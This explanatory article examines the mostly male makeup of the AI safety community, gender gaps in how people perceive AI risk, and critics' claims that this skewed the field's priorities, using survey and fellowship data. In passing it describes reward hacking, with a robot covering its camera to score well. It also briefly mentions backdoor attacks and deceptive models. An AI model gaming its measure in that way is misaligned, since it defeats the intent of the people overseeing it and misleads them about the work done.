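# Gender composition of the AI safety community and gender gaps in AI risk perception

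## The question and the terms needed to judge it

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and organizers who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them are men, and in technical research men may outnumber women by about nine to one. The community also has a reputation for alarm, because many of its members take seriously the chance that AI will kill all humans. In the general public, though, men worry less about AI than women do. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* reports that 68% of women and 58% of men think AI is advancing too quickly, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. In US surveys on many other hazards, white men have rated the risks lower than other groups have, a pattern that researchers call the white male effect.

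Critics of the field have argued that its male majority biased which AI risks it studied and how heavily it weighed them. The polls make that claim harder to assess, because if men tend to worry less about AI, a mostly male community should be relatively unworried about it.

The AI safety community could be mostly male even if women in the general public are more worried about AI than men are. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 people with the right technical training, 900 are men and 100 are women. If 10% of the men and 15% of the women are alarmed enough to change careers, the resulting community has 90 men and 15 women, a ratio of six to one. We can't tell from the male majority or from women's greater worry whether anything went wrong with the field's priorities.

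### The communities

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) trace the AI safety community to the early 2000s. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and follow its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The community typically fears that people will lose control of a highly capable system.

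Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated advanced AI as a threat to human existence. A standard problem is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot that gains points whenever it sees no dirt might cover its camera.

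Much of the community's staff and money comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Some effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, and others on threats to humanity's survival, such as AI and engineered pandemics.

AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. A typical case is an automated system that rejects a loan application and leaves the applicant no way to appeal. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Words such as injustice and disparity appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) appeared in the safety papers. Both sets of papers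 discussed transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but 95.4% of the papers neither engaged deeply with the other field's positions nor combined its concerns with their own.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both camps, which suggests some crossover.

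People disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that safety researchers often talk in ways that do not fit this definition. Using the simple definition would bring most of AI ethics into the field. This would change both the count of men and women and the list of risks under study, apart from any question of bias.

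### Four attitudes to a danger

A person who expresses concern about a danger may mean any of several things. A driver, for example, may judge a crash likely, which is a belief that can be right or wrong. A driver may also be risk-averse, which means disliking gambles. If one road always takes thirty minutes and another takes either twenty or forty with equal chance, both average thirty, but a risk-averse driver picks the first while agreeing with everybody else about the odds. Worry is a feeling, and a nervous driver may dread a crash that he or she considers improbable. Finally, concern may refer to priorities, and a driver who thinks a crash likely and worries about it may still spend this month's money on a leaking roof before new brakes.

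*Gender Effects in Young Road Users on Road Safety Attitudes, Behaviors* (Cordellieri, Baralla and colleagues, 2016) found a gender difference in worry about road accidents but no significant difference in their perceived likelihood. The survey covered 2,681 people aged 18 to 22 in nine European countries. Participants rated the risk of having an accident on a scale from one to ten, then rated how much that possibility worried them. Women worried more, by about four tenths of a standard deviation, a small to medium difference. However, the risk question asked for a comparison with other people of the same age, so the study could have missed a difference in how dangerous men and women think driving is in absolute terms.

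Climate research gives a second case, with a much larger sample. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2020) note in *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* that researchers sometimes use worry, concern, perceived seriousness and perceived risk interchangeably. They analysed answers from 44,387 people in 23 countries. Women scored 0.12 points higher than men on a five-point scale of worry, after adjustment for age, education, politics and beliefs about the causes and effects of climate change. Differences in those beliefs therefore cannot account for this small gap.

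Risk aversion is harder to measure than the road example suggests. *Testing Risk-Taking Behavior in Chinese Undergraduate Students* uses the standard categories of risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse, but notes that the same person can behave inconsistently across situations. Caution with money is therefore weak evidence of caution about AI. For the same reason, some psychologists use a questionnaire that covers money, health, recreation, ethics and social life separately. *Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic* explains that this questionnaire also distinguishes how risky an activity seems to people from how much the perceived risk deters them. That distinction matters for AI policy because two people may agree that a new system has a 95% chance of doing great good and a 5% chance of causing disaster, yet only the more risk-averse one may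 want to delay it.

Most polls on AI measure only one or two of these attitudes, and headlines often don't make clear which. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but someone could reasonably be concerned while putting the chance at 1%. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), with more than 5,000 respondents, also measured feelings. It found that women more often associate AI with worry and anxiety, and men more often with curiosity and excitement. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked separate questions about worry, the likelihood of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and which threats were most likely to cause it.

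People can support regulating AI without treating it as a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low when pollsters list it beside others. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, which is a view about likelihood rather than priority. Many others objected that different problems should come first.

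Pew's question about speed does not isolate any of the four. A woman might answer "too quickly" because she expects a disaster, because she dislikes taking risks, because the news makes her anxious, or because she wants schools and hospitals to get the attention instead. The ten-point gap between women and men could come from any mixture of these reasons.

### Emphasis and weight

The charge of bias also needs to be split into two claims, one about emphasis (which risks the field chose to study) and one about weight (how probable and how important it judged those risks to be). A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 1% and still spend a career on it, because the death of everyone would be so great a loss. A colleague might put the chance at 20% but work on sexual deepfakes, because she sees something useful to do about them. Papers, grants and job advertisements are evidence of emphasis,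 but judging weight requires knowing what probabilities and rankings people would give.

Critics often make both charges at once. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that attention to improbable catastrophes draws talent and money away from people AI already harms. This combines a judgement of weight (the catastrophes are improbable) with a complaint about emphasis (the resources went to the wrong place), and one can accept either without the other. The complaint about emphasis also depends on what other people are doing. If AI ethics researchers study discrimination and safety researchers study loss of control, that may be a reasonable division of labour. It becomes a problem when the two groups compete for the same funding and public attention, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they do.

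The public gender gap is a problem for the charge about weight. If men worry less because they estimate the danger to be lower, and they keep those estimates when they join the field, then a male majority would have lowered the field's estimate of extinction risk. Anyone who says that men inflated the risk has to show that the pattern reverses among the people who join. The charge about emphasis doesn't have this problem, since men and women could be equally alarmed about different things.

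Even if the field were proven to be biased in which risks it emphasized, those risks could still be real. Whether AI could cause extinction depends on facts about AI, not on who investigated them first. Similarly, a town council made up of motorists might spend its whole safety budget on preventing motorway crashes and nothing on pavements. Pedestrians could fairly complain, but motorway crashes would still be a real danger.

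### What the claim of bias requires

Four conditions must all hold. The field must be disproportionately male. The men and women who could join it must differ on the relevant question. That difference must not come only from training or selection, and it must have affected the field's agenda.

The word "disproportionately" requires a comparison group. A field that recruits from computer science may have no higher a proportion of men than computer science does, in which case its own hiring is unlikely to be the cause of the imbalance. Its agenda could still suffer from the absence of some points of view, whatever kept the people who hold them away. The general population is therefore the better comparison for claims about the agenda.

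The second condition is about potential recruits rather than the public. A gap in worry among American adults is weak evidence of whether men and women with doctorates in machine learning would give different probabilities of catastrophe. The question asked also has to match the charge. A difference in preferred research topics supports a claim about emphasis but not about weight.

A difference in training can look like an effect of gender. Suppose that the women in a field had mostly studied law and the men mostly computer science, and that the women cared more about regulation. The difference might disappear if women and men with the same training were compared. Recruiting more women programmers would then do little to raise the field's concern about regulation, while recruiting more lawyers of either gender would raise it considerably. Selection can also hide a gender difference. The forums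 and career advice that Ahmed and colleagues describe attract people who already find the community's arguments persuasive, so the men and women who join may agree with one another far more than men and women outside do.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Members' average opinion shapes an agenda only if members have a say in it, and a few early writers and donors may have had much more influence than most. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to effective altruist and longtermist organisations (longtermists give great moral weight to the interests of future generations). A donor on that scale can redirect research without anyone in the field changing their mind, and the choices of a handful of men are poor evidence of what men in general prefer. The agenda has also widened over time. According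 to *Studying People to Study AI*, AI safety responded to its critics by taking in subjects such as technical governance, so a bias in its early years need not describe the field in 2026.

### Sex and gender in the surveys

"Sex ratio" here means the number of men per woman in a group. The term is customary, though the surveys behind the figure mostly record self-reported gender. "Gender gap" means the women's figure minus the men's on the same question, so the gap on Pew's question about speed is plus ten points. Neither term implies that a difference is biological.

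Most surveys have too few non-binary respondents to report separately, and Pew Research Center gives figures for men and women only. If 1% of its sample were non-binary, that would be about 51 people, and any percentage for them would have a margin of error of roughly 14 points. A survey of about a hundred alignment researchers might include one non-binary person or none.

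## What critics say the male majority did to the field's priorities

Critics have complained for at least ten years that fear of future AI systems distracts researchers from the harm that existing systems do. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) made that complaint in *Nature*. That year Crawford also wrote a *New York Times* essay on AI's "white guy problem", a phrase that joins race and gender. Few critics blame men as such for the priorities of AI safety. The best-known texts usually list gender alongside race, class, wealth and ideology, and most of the evidence concerns those other factors.

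### What the critics say about gender

The most explicit claim about gender comes from Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who led Twitter's AI ethics team. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), she said that people who fear an AI apocalypse tend to share a race, a gender and an income level. She argued that they seldom suffer structural inequality because they are wealthy enough, white enough or "male enough to get out of it", and so they think the world's biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. On this account, being male can be enough by itself to escape inequality. Chowdhury offered no data for the claim. The article profiles five women who warned about biased or harmful systems and contrasts them with prominent men such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. Because the journalist selected these individuals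 for contrast, the article can't show how men and women in general choose their topics.

Other critics mainly blame the field's ideas. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the study of existential risk as insiders. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They object to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism (the view that people should explore technologically enhanced forms of life), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being) and a strong form of longtermism. Gender is one of nine respects in which they call the field too uniform, along with income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, nationality, religion and professional background. Their only figure on gender is old and describes a different group. It comes from a 2007 survey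 of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of 760 respondents were male. Cremer and Kemp (2024), the book version of *Democratising Risk*, also makes an objection about power, that the approach fits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the danger.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks) to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres think this drive inherited sexism from eugenics, along with racism, xenophobia, classism and ableism. Because their claim is about the origin of beliefs that men and women alike can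 hold or reject, counting men and women in the field would do little to test it. They also criticize companies racing to build the technology, which many people in AI safety want to slow down.

More recent critics have mostly looked at what is missing from the agenda. Swali (2023), in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, noted that the summit's published programme referred to global inequalities but did not mention gender. Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Geographies of Hope*, write that the feminist perspective "remains marginalized" in AI safety. Their main example is sexual deepfakes. They cite a 2023 count of 95,820 deepfake videos, of which 98% were pornographic, and women made up 99% of the victims. These figures are strong evidence that the harm falls on women, but Huang and her co-authors use "AI safety" broadly enough to include national laws and the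 rules of social media platforms, and they did not test whether the neglect was related to the sex ratio of safety researchers.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, measured the omission of race from AI safety research. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for gender, and such a count would show what the field left out but not why.

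Critics suggest four ways a male majority might have shaped the field's agenda. Researchers may study harms they can imagine suffering, recruit people like themselves, discount warnings from outsiders, or favour abstract problems that suit their training.

### Harms that researchers can imagine suffering

The best example in the critics' favour is Joy Buolamwini's work on face recognition, because a man whose face the software always recognised would have had less reason to look for its failures. As a computer science student, she noticed that face-detection software often failed to detect her dark-skinned face. When she later put on a white Halloween mask, the software detected it. She and Gebru then tested commercial systems and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men.

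Personal experience can lead a researcher to a harm that others overlooked, but it doesn't follow that men, lacking such experiences, turn to extinction instead. AI that killed everyone would kill men and women alike, so neither needs personal experience of harm to fear it. Chowdhury's argument seems to be that people with few troubles of their own can pay more attention to remote ones. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with other facts. Few of the effective altruists who work on global poverty or animal welfare face these problems themselves. And among the machine-learning researchers surveyed for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), being male was associated with giving AI safety research a lower priority.

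Researchers can also find harms that they haven't suffered. For example, Chowdhury's team at Twitter ran an experiment on nearly two million accounts and found that the site's algorithm amplified the political right more often than the left. But researchers' experience may well influence which experiments they decide are worth running.

### Recruiting people like themselves

Gebru says gatekeeping keeps certain people from influencing the future of technology. When she founded her institute, she hired labour organisers and refugee advocates, people she thought universities and companies would never have let her employ. Cremer and Kemp describe existential risk research as similarly narrow, with most of the field working in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and much of the money coming from billionaires.

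People may choose colleagues with similar training and end up with mostly men as a result. *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* (2021) offers some support for this. AI researchers in general tended to collaborate with people from similar research backgrounds, while collaborations between men and women became more common over time. The pool of potential collaborators was also mostly male, since women made up only 22% of the Canadian AI researchers in the data. Safety researchers are not alone in working mostly within their own field. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers working with each other.

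Women have held influential positions in the field, which is an obvious reply to the charge of exclusion. Cari Tuna co-founded Open Philanthropy, which by December 2021 had made $196 million of grants on potential risks from AI. Katja Grace was the lead author of a survey of machine-learning researchers that the philosopher Toby Ord relied on for his estimate of AI risk in *The Precipice*, one of the field's best-known books. Cremer criticised the field while holding a post at one of its main institutes. These cases refute the idea that men alone decided where the money went or what counted as evidence, but not a claim about averages, because a field can have a few powerful women and still turn away many others, or lose them later through harassment.

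Hiring bias, if proven, would help explain the sex ratio, but it would explain the field's priorities only if the women the field turned away would have worked on different problems.

### Discounting warnings from outsiders

The central example is Gebru's departure from Google. In 2020 she and six colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They warned that models trained on text from the internet would repeat its prejudices. Google asked its employees to take their names off the paper, and Gebru left after a dispute about this. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the paper raised valid concerns but ignored too much relevant research. In May 2023 Hinton's warnings about AI made the front page of the New York Times, and Rolling Stone's reporter asked what might have happened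 if people had listened to Gebru earlier.

The story is weaker evidence about AI safety than it appears. Gebru clashed with managers at Google, which had a commercial interest in language models. Hinton told the magazine that he had no dealings with her there, and that he stayed silent about her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. Gebru's paper was about prejudice, while Hinton feared that machines would take over, so newspapers may have preferred the more dramatic warning regardless of who gave it. In 2016 Ryan Calo, a man, joined Crawford in complaining that deployed systems were being neglected, and safety researchers may have ignored him just as readily.

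Hinton considers the possibility that digital intelligence could replace humans a more serious threat than discrimination by AI systems, though he added that people urgently need to confront discrimination too. In an interview that Silva and Oduro quote, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said more bluntly that other issues "cease to even matter" once we are all extinct.

This argument from severity usually rests on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the about eight billion people alive now. Some longtermists also count everyone who could live in the future. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> such people, which would make the same project worth ten billion lives.

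Tegmark's argument is open to several good objections. Nobody can easily tell whether a research project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, one in a billion or not at all. Many people also doubt that a possible future life counts as much as an existing one. Cremer and Kemp make both points and add that only 23.6% of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. These objections apply equally whether a man or a woman makes the argument.

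Even if extinction is the more severe risk, safety researchers should still listen to people who have studied or suffered discrimination. Judging that discrimination matters less than extinction requires knowing roughly how much damage discrimination does, and those people are the best source. If researchers dismissed them before hearing them out, their ranking of the two risks would be unreliable even if it happened to be correct.

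### Problems that suit a technical training

A field full of mathematicians and programmers might prefer problems with proofs or scores and neglect harms that researchers can study only by talking to people. Silva and Oduro's figures fit this explanation well. Of the safety papers they examined, 93.8% relied on automated metrics and 1.1% studied people. Of the ethics papers, 68.5% used automated metrics and 10.5% studied people.

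Silva and Oduro also report that only 11.3% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups. They did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as such a harm, so a paper about preventing human extinction could fall among the other 88.7%.

The breakdown by topic is also evidence against the claim that the field is preoccupied with catastrophe. Of the safety papers, 72% were about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, biological risks, deceptive models or ways of keeping control of a model that may be working against its users. The true share of work on catastrophe is probably higher, because many people study interpretability in the hope of catching deceptive models, and safety organisations publish much of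 their work outside conferences. Even so, the choice of published topics seems to depend more on what machine-learning researchers know how to do than on how bad the possible harms are.

Engineers have a partial defence. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics: calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a system. A researcher may do more good by choosing a problem they can make progress on than by choosing the gravest problem and getting nowhere.

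The link from training to gender is indirect, since women with doctorates in machine learning may like the same problems as their male colleagues. *Gender-Specific Patterns* found that women's research profiles were slightly less diverse than men's, so it gives no reason to expect that hiring more women from AI research would broaden the range of methods. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that analytic moral philosophers dominated the top of existential risk research may be more accurate, because it concerns professional background rather than gender.

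### Evidence that could settle the matter

Each of these explanations would leave different traces, so researchers could test them separately.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers study harms they can imagine suffering | Among people with the same training and job, women more often study harms that fall mainly on women | Men and women with the same training and job choose the same topics |
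| Members recruit people like themselves | Equally qualified women get fewer interviews, grants or job offers than men | Women receive the same share of offers as their share of qualified applicants |
| Members discount warnings from outsiders, especially women | Safety researchers rate an identical argument lower when it carries a woman's name | They rate it the same, or men from AI ethics get an equally cold reception |
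| Members favour problems that suit their training | New members' topics follow their degrees, and more men hold the technical degrees | Computer scientists and social scientists who join choose similar topics |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may already contain some of the data needed to compare how men and women of similar background rank AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think. The 272 participants included 184 men and 71 women, and the organisers recorded each person's gender, type of employer and areas of expertise. Anyone with the individual answers could make the comparison, but with only 71 women, it would be very imprecise within one specialism.

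### Does it matter who made the argument?

Defenders of AI safety can object that this criticism commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. Cremer and Kemp accept the principle, writing that representativeness "says nothing about" whether the philosophical foundations of the approach they criticise are right.

The objection is weaker against judgements that nobody can check. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear how anyone could evaluate the accuracy of such estimates. A reader who accepts the number is partly trusting Ord's judgement, so it is reasonable to ask what might have influenced it. A juror may ask whether a witness was wearing her glasses because we know that poor eyesight affects what people see. The critics would need similar evidence that being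 male affects estimates of catastrophe, and in which direction.

In their best argument, critics accept that all of the field's answers may be sound but question its choice of questions. For example, a safety team might correctly measure how much abusive language a filter blocks but never check whose ordinary speech it also blocks. Silva and Oduro point to several papers showing that such filters, and some kinds of alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. The researchers published this work as ethics research, although the harm came from safety measures.

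The same thing can happen with gender. Swali mentions AI models for predicting liver disease that missed it more often in women than in men. If a model catches 90% of cases in men and 60% in women, and nine in ten of the test patients with the disease are men, it catches 87% of cases overall. Reporting only that figure would be accurate but would hide the gap. Work on catastrophic risks can have similar gaps. Swali points out that a biological weapon could damage reproductive health, and that AI could help someone design a pathogen to attack one gender. A team could miss both possibilities even if the rest of its work was sound.

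We can't predict from this argument what a mostly male field will miss. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that white and Asian English-speaking men dominate AI research, and warns that a uniform community may neglect problems specific to India and other non-Western countries. But it also argues against waiting for proof before acting on dangers that have not yet materialised. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the disastrous tenth. This is a worry that researchers will take unprecedented catastrophes too lightly, whereas most critics of AI safety allege that the field takes them too seriously.

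Cremer and Kemp make a more general case for diversity. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used mathematics and computer simulations to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a uniform group whose members are individually better. This diversity is in how people think, so recruiting women would help to the extent that they approach the problems differently from the men already there. Cremer and Kemp also want citizens' assemblies to have a say in which risks to take. Some effective altruists reply that funders who needed broad agreement could rarely back a neglected cause, since causes are often neglected because most people don't care about them.

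AI ethics researchers already ask many of the questions that safety researchers leave out, but Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. A safety researcher could easily spend years working on language filters without meeting anyone who had studied whose speech those filters block.

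## How many men and women work in AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of the AI safety community, so every estimate of its sex ratio comes from a voluntary survey or one programme's records. Published figures range from about two men per woman in the wider EA movement to 12 among the mentors at one research fellowship. Much of that spread comes from differences in who is counted as part of the field.

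### Technical alignment researchers

The figure of nine men per woman in technical research comes from AE Studio, a for-profit company that does alignment research. In 2024 it ran two online surveys, one for alignment researchers and one for effective altruists who do not work on technical alignment. About 125 people answered the first and 250 the second, nearly all after seeing posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion websites that both communities use. AE Studio gave $40 to a charity or research organisation for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had grant funding, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes and covered demographics, personality, moral values and opinions about the field.

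Men outnumbered women by nearly nine to one among the alignment researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30. About 40% had spent at least two years in the field, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

AE Studio's sample of 125 people had about nine men for every woman, which means it included about a dozen women. Even if AE Studio had picked its respondents at random, the true share of women could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%, or between about 16 and five men per woman.

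The respondents chose to take part, and readers disagreed about who they were. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey partway through, guessed that a little-known company would mostly attract junior people with time to spare, and that the "leaders" in the sample ran small, informal groups. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents were funded and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. It listed about two dozen organisations where they worked, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and pointed out that $40 for 15 minutes comes to $160 an hour.

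The reply is good evidence that most respondents worked on alignment. It is weaker evidence of their seniority, since a single researcher was enough to put an organisation on the list. AE Studio made 93 donations on behalf of alignment researchers, who directed 63 of them to AI Safety Camp or MATS. Both programmes train newcomers, which weakly supports the commenter's view.

If junior people dominated the sample, the nine-to-one ratio may understate the imbalance, because newcomers seem to include more women. AE Studio found about five men per woman among respondents with less than six months' experience and about eight among those with less than a year. But both subgroups are small, since only about a quarter of respondents (roughly 30 people, three or four of them women) had a year or less of experience.

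### Trainees and their mentors

MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with established ones, has a similar difference by seniority. In winter 2023–24, it had about four men per woman among its scholars and 12 among their mentors. The ratio among applicants fell from 4.6 men per woman that winter to 2.6 for summer 2024.

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers the next four cohorts. It counts applicants and those who "passed", meaning they met the mentors' standard.

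| Cohort | Men applying | Women applying | Men per woman | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 377 | 126 | 3.0 | 31 (8.2%) | 14 (11.1%) |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 597 | 228 | 2.6 | 42 (7.0%) | 12 (5.3%) |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 484 | 205 | 2.4 | 45 (9.3%) | 21 (10.2%) |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 2.1 | 76 (8.3%) | 30 (7.0%) |

The number of people who passed differs from the number who became fellows. The summer 2025 programme had 98 fellows, according to MATS, but the gender data for that cohort include only 56 people who passed, two of them non-binary. The gender figures also cover only 1,373 of the about 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026. The analysis also leaves out mentors, so the 12-to-one ratio from 2023–24 may be out of date.

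MATS counts people when they apply, so women leaving the programme can't explain the ratio's fall from 3.0 to 2.1. Either more women want to do this work or MATS has become better at reaching them, and its data don't show which. MATS also offers tracks in policy and governance, and a shift of applicants towards those tracks could lower the overall ratio even if the ratio among programmers stayed the same.

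### Policy staff, organisers and the EA movement

Figures for AI governance staff are hard to find, but some signs suggest that the ratio of men to women is lower than in technical research. Among 719 applicants to two MATS programmes in 2024 and early 2025, governance was the research interest that skewed most towards women. The Delphi panel that ranked AI risks had 2.6 men per woman, though an expert panel is weak evidence about the makeup of governance staff.

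Surveys of researchers also leave out organisers. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 EA Survey, 20.2% of men and 14% of women gave research as their main career strategy. Women were more likely than men to choose building organisations (13% against 7.8%) or building the community (8.5% against 5%). If women in AI safety make similar choices, counting only researchers will make the community look more male than it is.

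The overall ratio of men to women depends on how many people do each kind of work. Suppose the community had 600 technical researchers, with nine men per woman, and 400 policy staff, funders and organisers, with 2.6 men per woman. It would then have about 171 women and 829 men, or nearly five men per woman. The reported ratio could therefore be nine, nearly five or 2.6, depending on which groups are counted.

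The EA Survey has the longest run of figures on gender, though it covers the whole movement.

| Year | People who gave their gender | Women (95% confidence interval) | Men | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 22.5% (19.7–25.4) | 75.9% | 3.4 |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 24.2% (22.2–26.2) | 73.8% | 3.1 |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 26.1% (23.5–28.8) | 71.8% | 2.7 |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 29.8% (28.0–31.6) | 67.9% | 2.3 |
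| 2019 | 2,111 | 27.5% (25.5–29.5) | 70.2% | 2.6 |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 26.5% (24.2–28.8) | 70.5% | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 29.3% (27.6–31.0) | 66.2% | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 26.3% (24.2–28.4) | 68.8% | 2.6 |

The share of women rose until 2018 and has since fluctuated without a clear trend. The confidence intervals account for chance, but not for differences between people who answer the survey and those who don't, and nobody knows the true make-up of the movement. The latest fall, from 29.3% to 26.3%, is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the number of people answering the question also fell by 41%. Women may have left the movement or just stopped taking the survey.

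AE Studio's two surveys suggest that women make up a far higher share of the EA movement as a whole than of alignment research. It would therefore be a mistake to use the EA figures for AI safety, or to use the nine-to-one ratio to describe EA.

### How much comes from the recruiting pool

Some of the imbalance comes from the fields that AI safety recruits from. If we take AE Studio's figure at face value, women make up 10% of alignment researchers, 40 percentage points short of half. The table shows how much of that shortfall already exists in several pools the field might recruit from. The first three figures come from a WomenTech Network compilation. The last comes from UN Women, as reported in Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026).

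| Pool | Women | Men per woman | Part of the shortfall already present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide, 2024 | 30.5% | 2.3 | 49% |
| Technical employees at major machine-learning companies | 20% | 4.0 | 75% |
| New US doctorates in AI research, 2024 | 17.3% | 4.8 | 82% |
| AI research positions, worldwide | 16% | 5.3 | 85% |

The LinkedIn figure covers many people who don't do research, so the last three pools are closer matches for alignment. Based on those three, the pool's contribution is three-quarters or more. Recent hiring looks much the same. Women made up 18% of new US hires with the title "Member of Technical Staff" in 2025, according to The Persistent, and AI labs often give that title to researchers and engineers. Neighbouring disciplines are also mostly male, with men making up about 80% of software engineering and physics and 60% of mathematics,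 according to MATS.

The rest of the gap could be quite small. AE Studio's sample included only about a dozen women, so the true share of women in alignment might be as high as 17%, about the same as among new AI doctorates. It might also be 6%, in which case alignment research would be deterring or losing most of the women it could have had.

AI ethics would be a useful comparison because it also recruits computer scientists, but figures for its sex ratio are hard to find. The prominence of women such as Gebru and Buolamwini doesn't show how many women work in the field. If AI ethics had far more women with the same technical degrees, a shortage of women in computing would be a weaker explanation for the gender gap in AI safety.

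### Networks, applications and departures

Some of the remaining gap could come from recruitment through personal networks. At MATS, staff choose advisors, the advisors rate prospective mentors, and the mentors pick fellows, so people already in the field strongly influence who enters it. MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations were a stronger signal for selection than any other type of reference, and recommended drawing reviewers' attention to them. A capable woman who knew few people in a mostly male field would be at a disadvantage. MATS could check its records to see whether women have fewer of these references than men.

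So far there is little sign that selection puts women at a disadvantage. Across the four MATS cohorts from 7.0 to 10.0, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, a difference well within chance. Women had the higher pass rate in two cohorts and men in the other two. In summer 2026 MATS moved to a more centralised, partly blinded review. If mentors had been marking women down, this should have raised women's pass rate relative to men's, but it went from slightly above men's in the previous cohort to slightly below it that summer.

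Equal pass rates do not rule out bias. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, they should pass more often. Networks can also affect who hears about a fellowship or is encouraged to apply.

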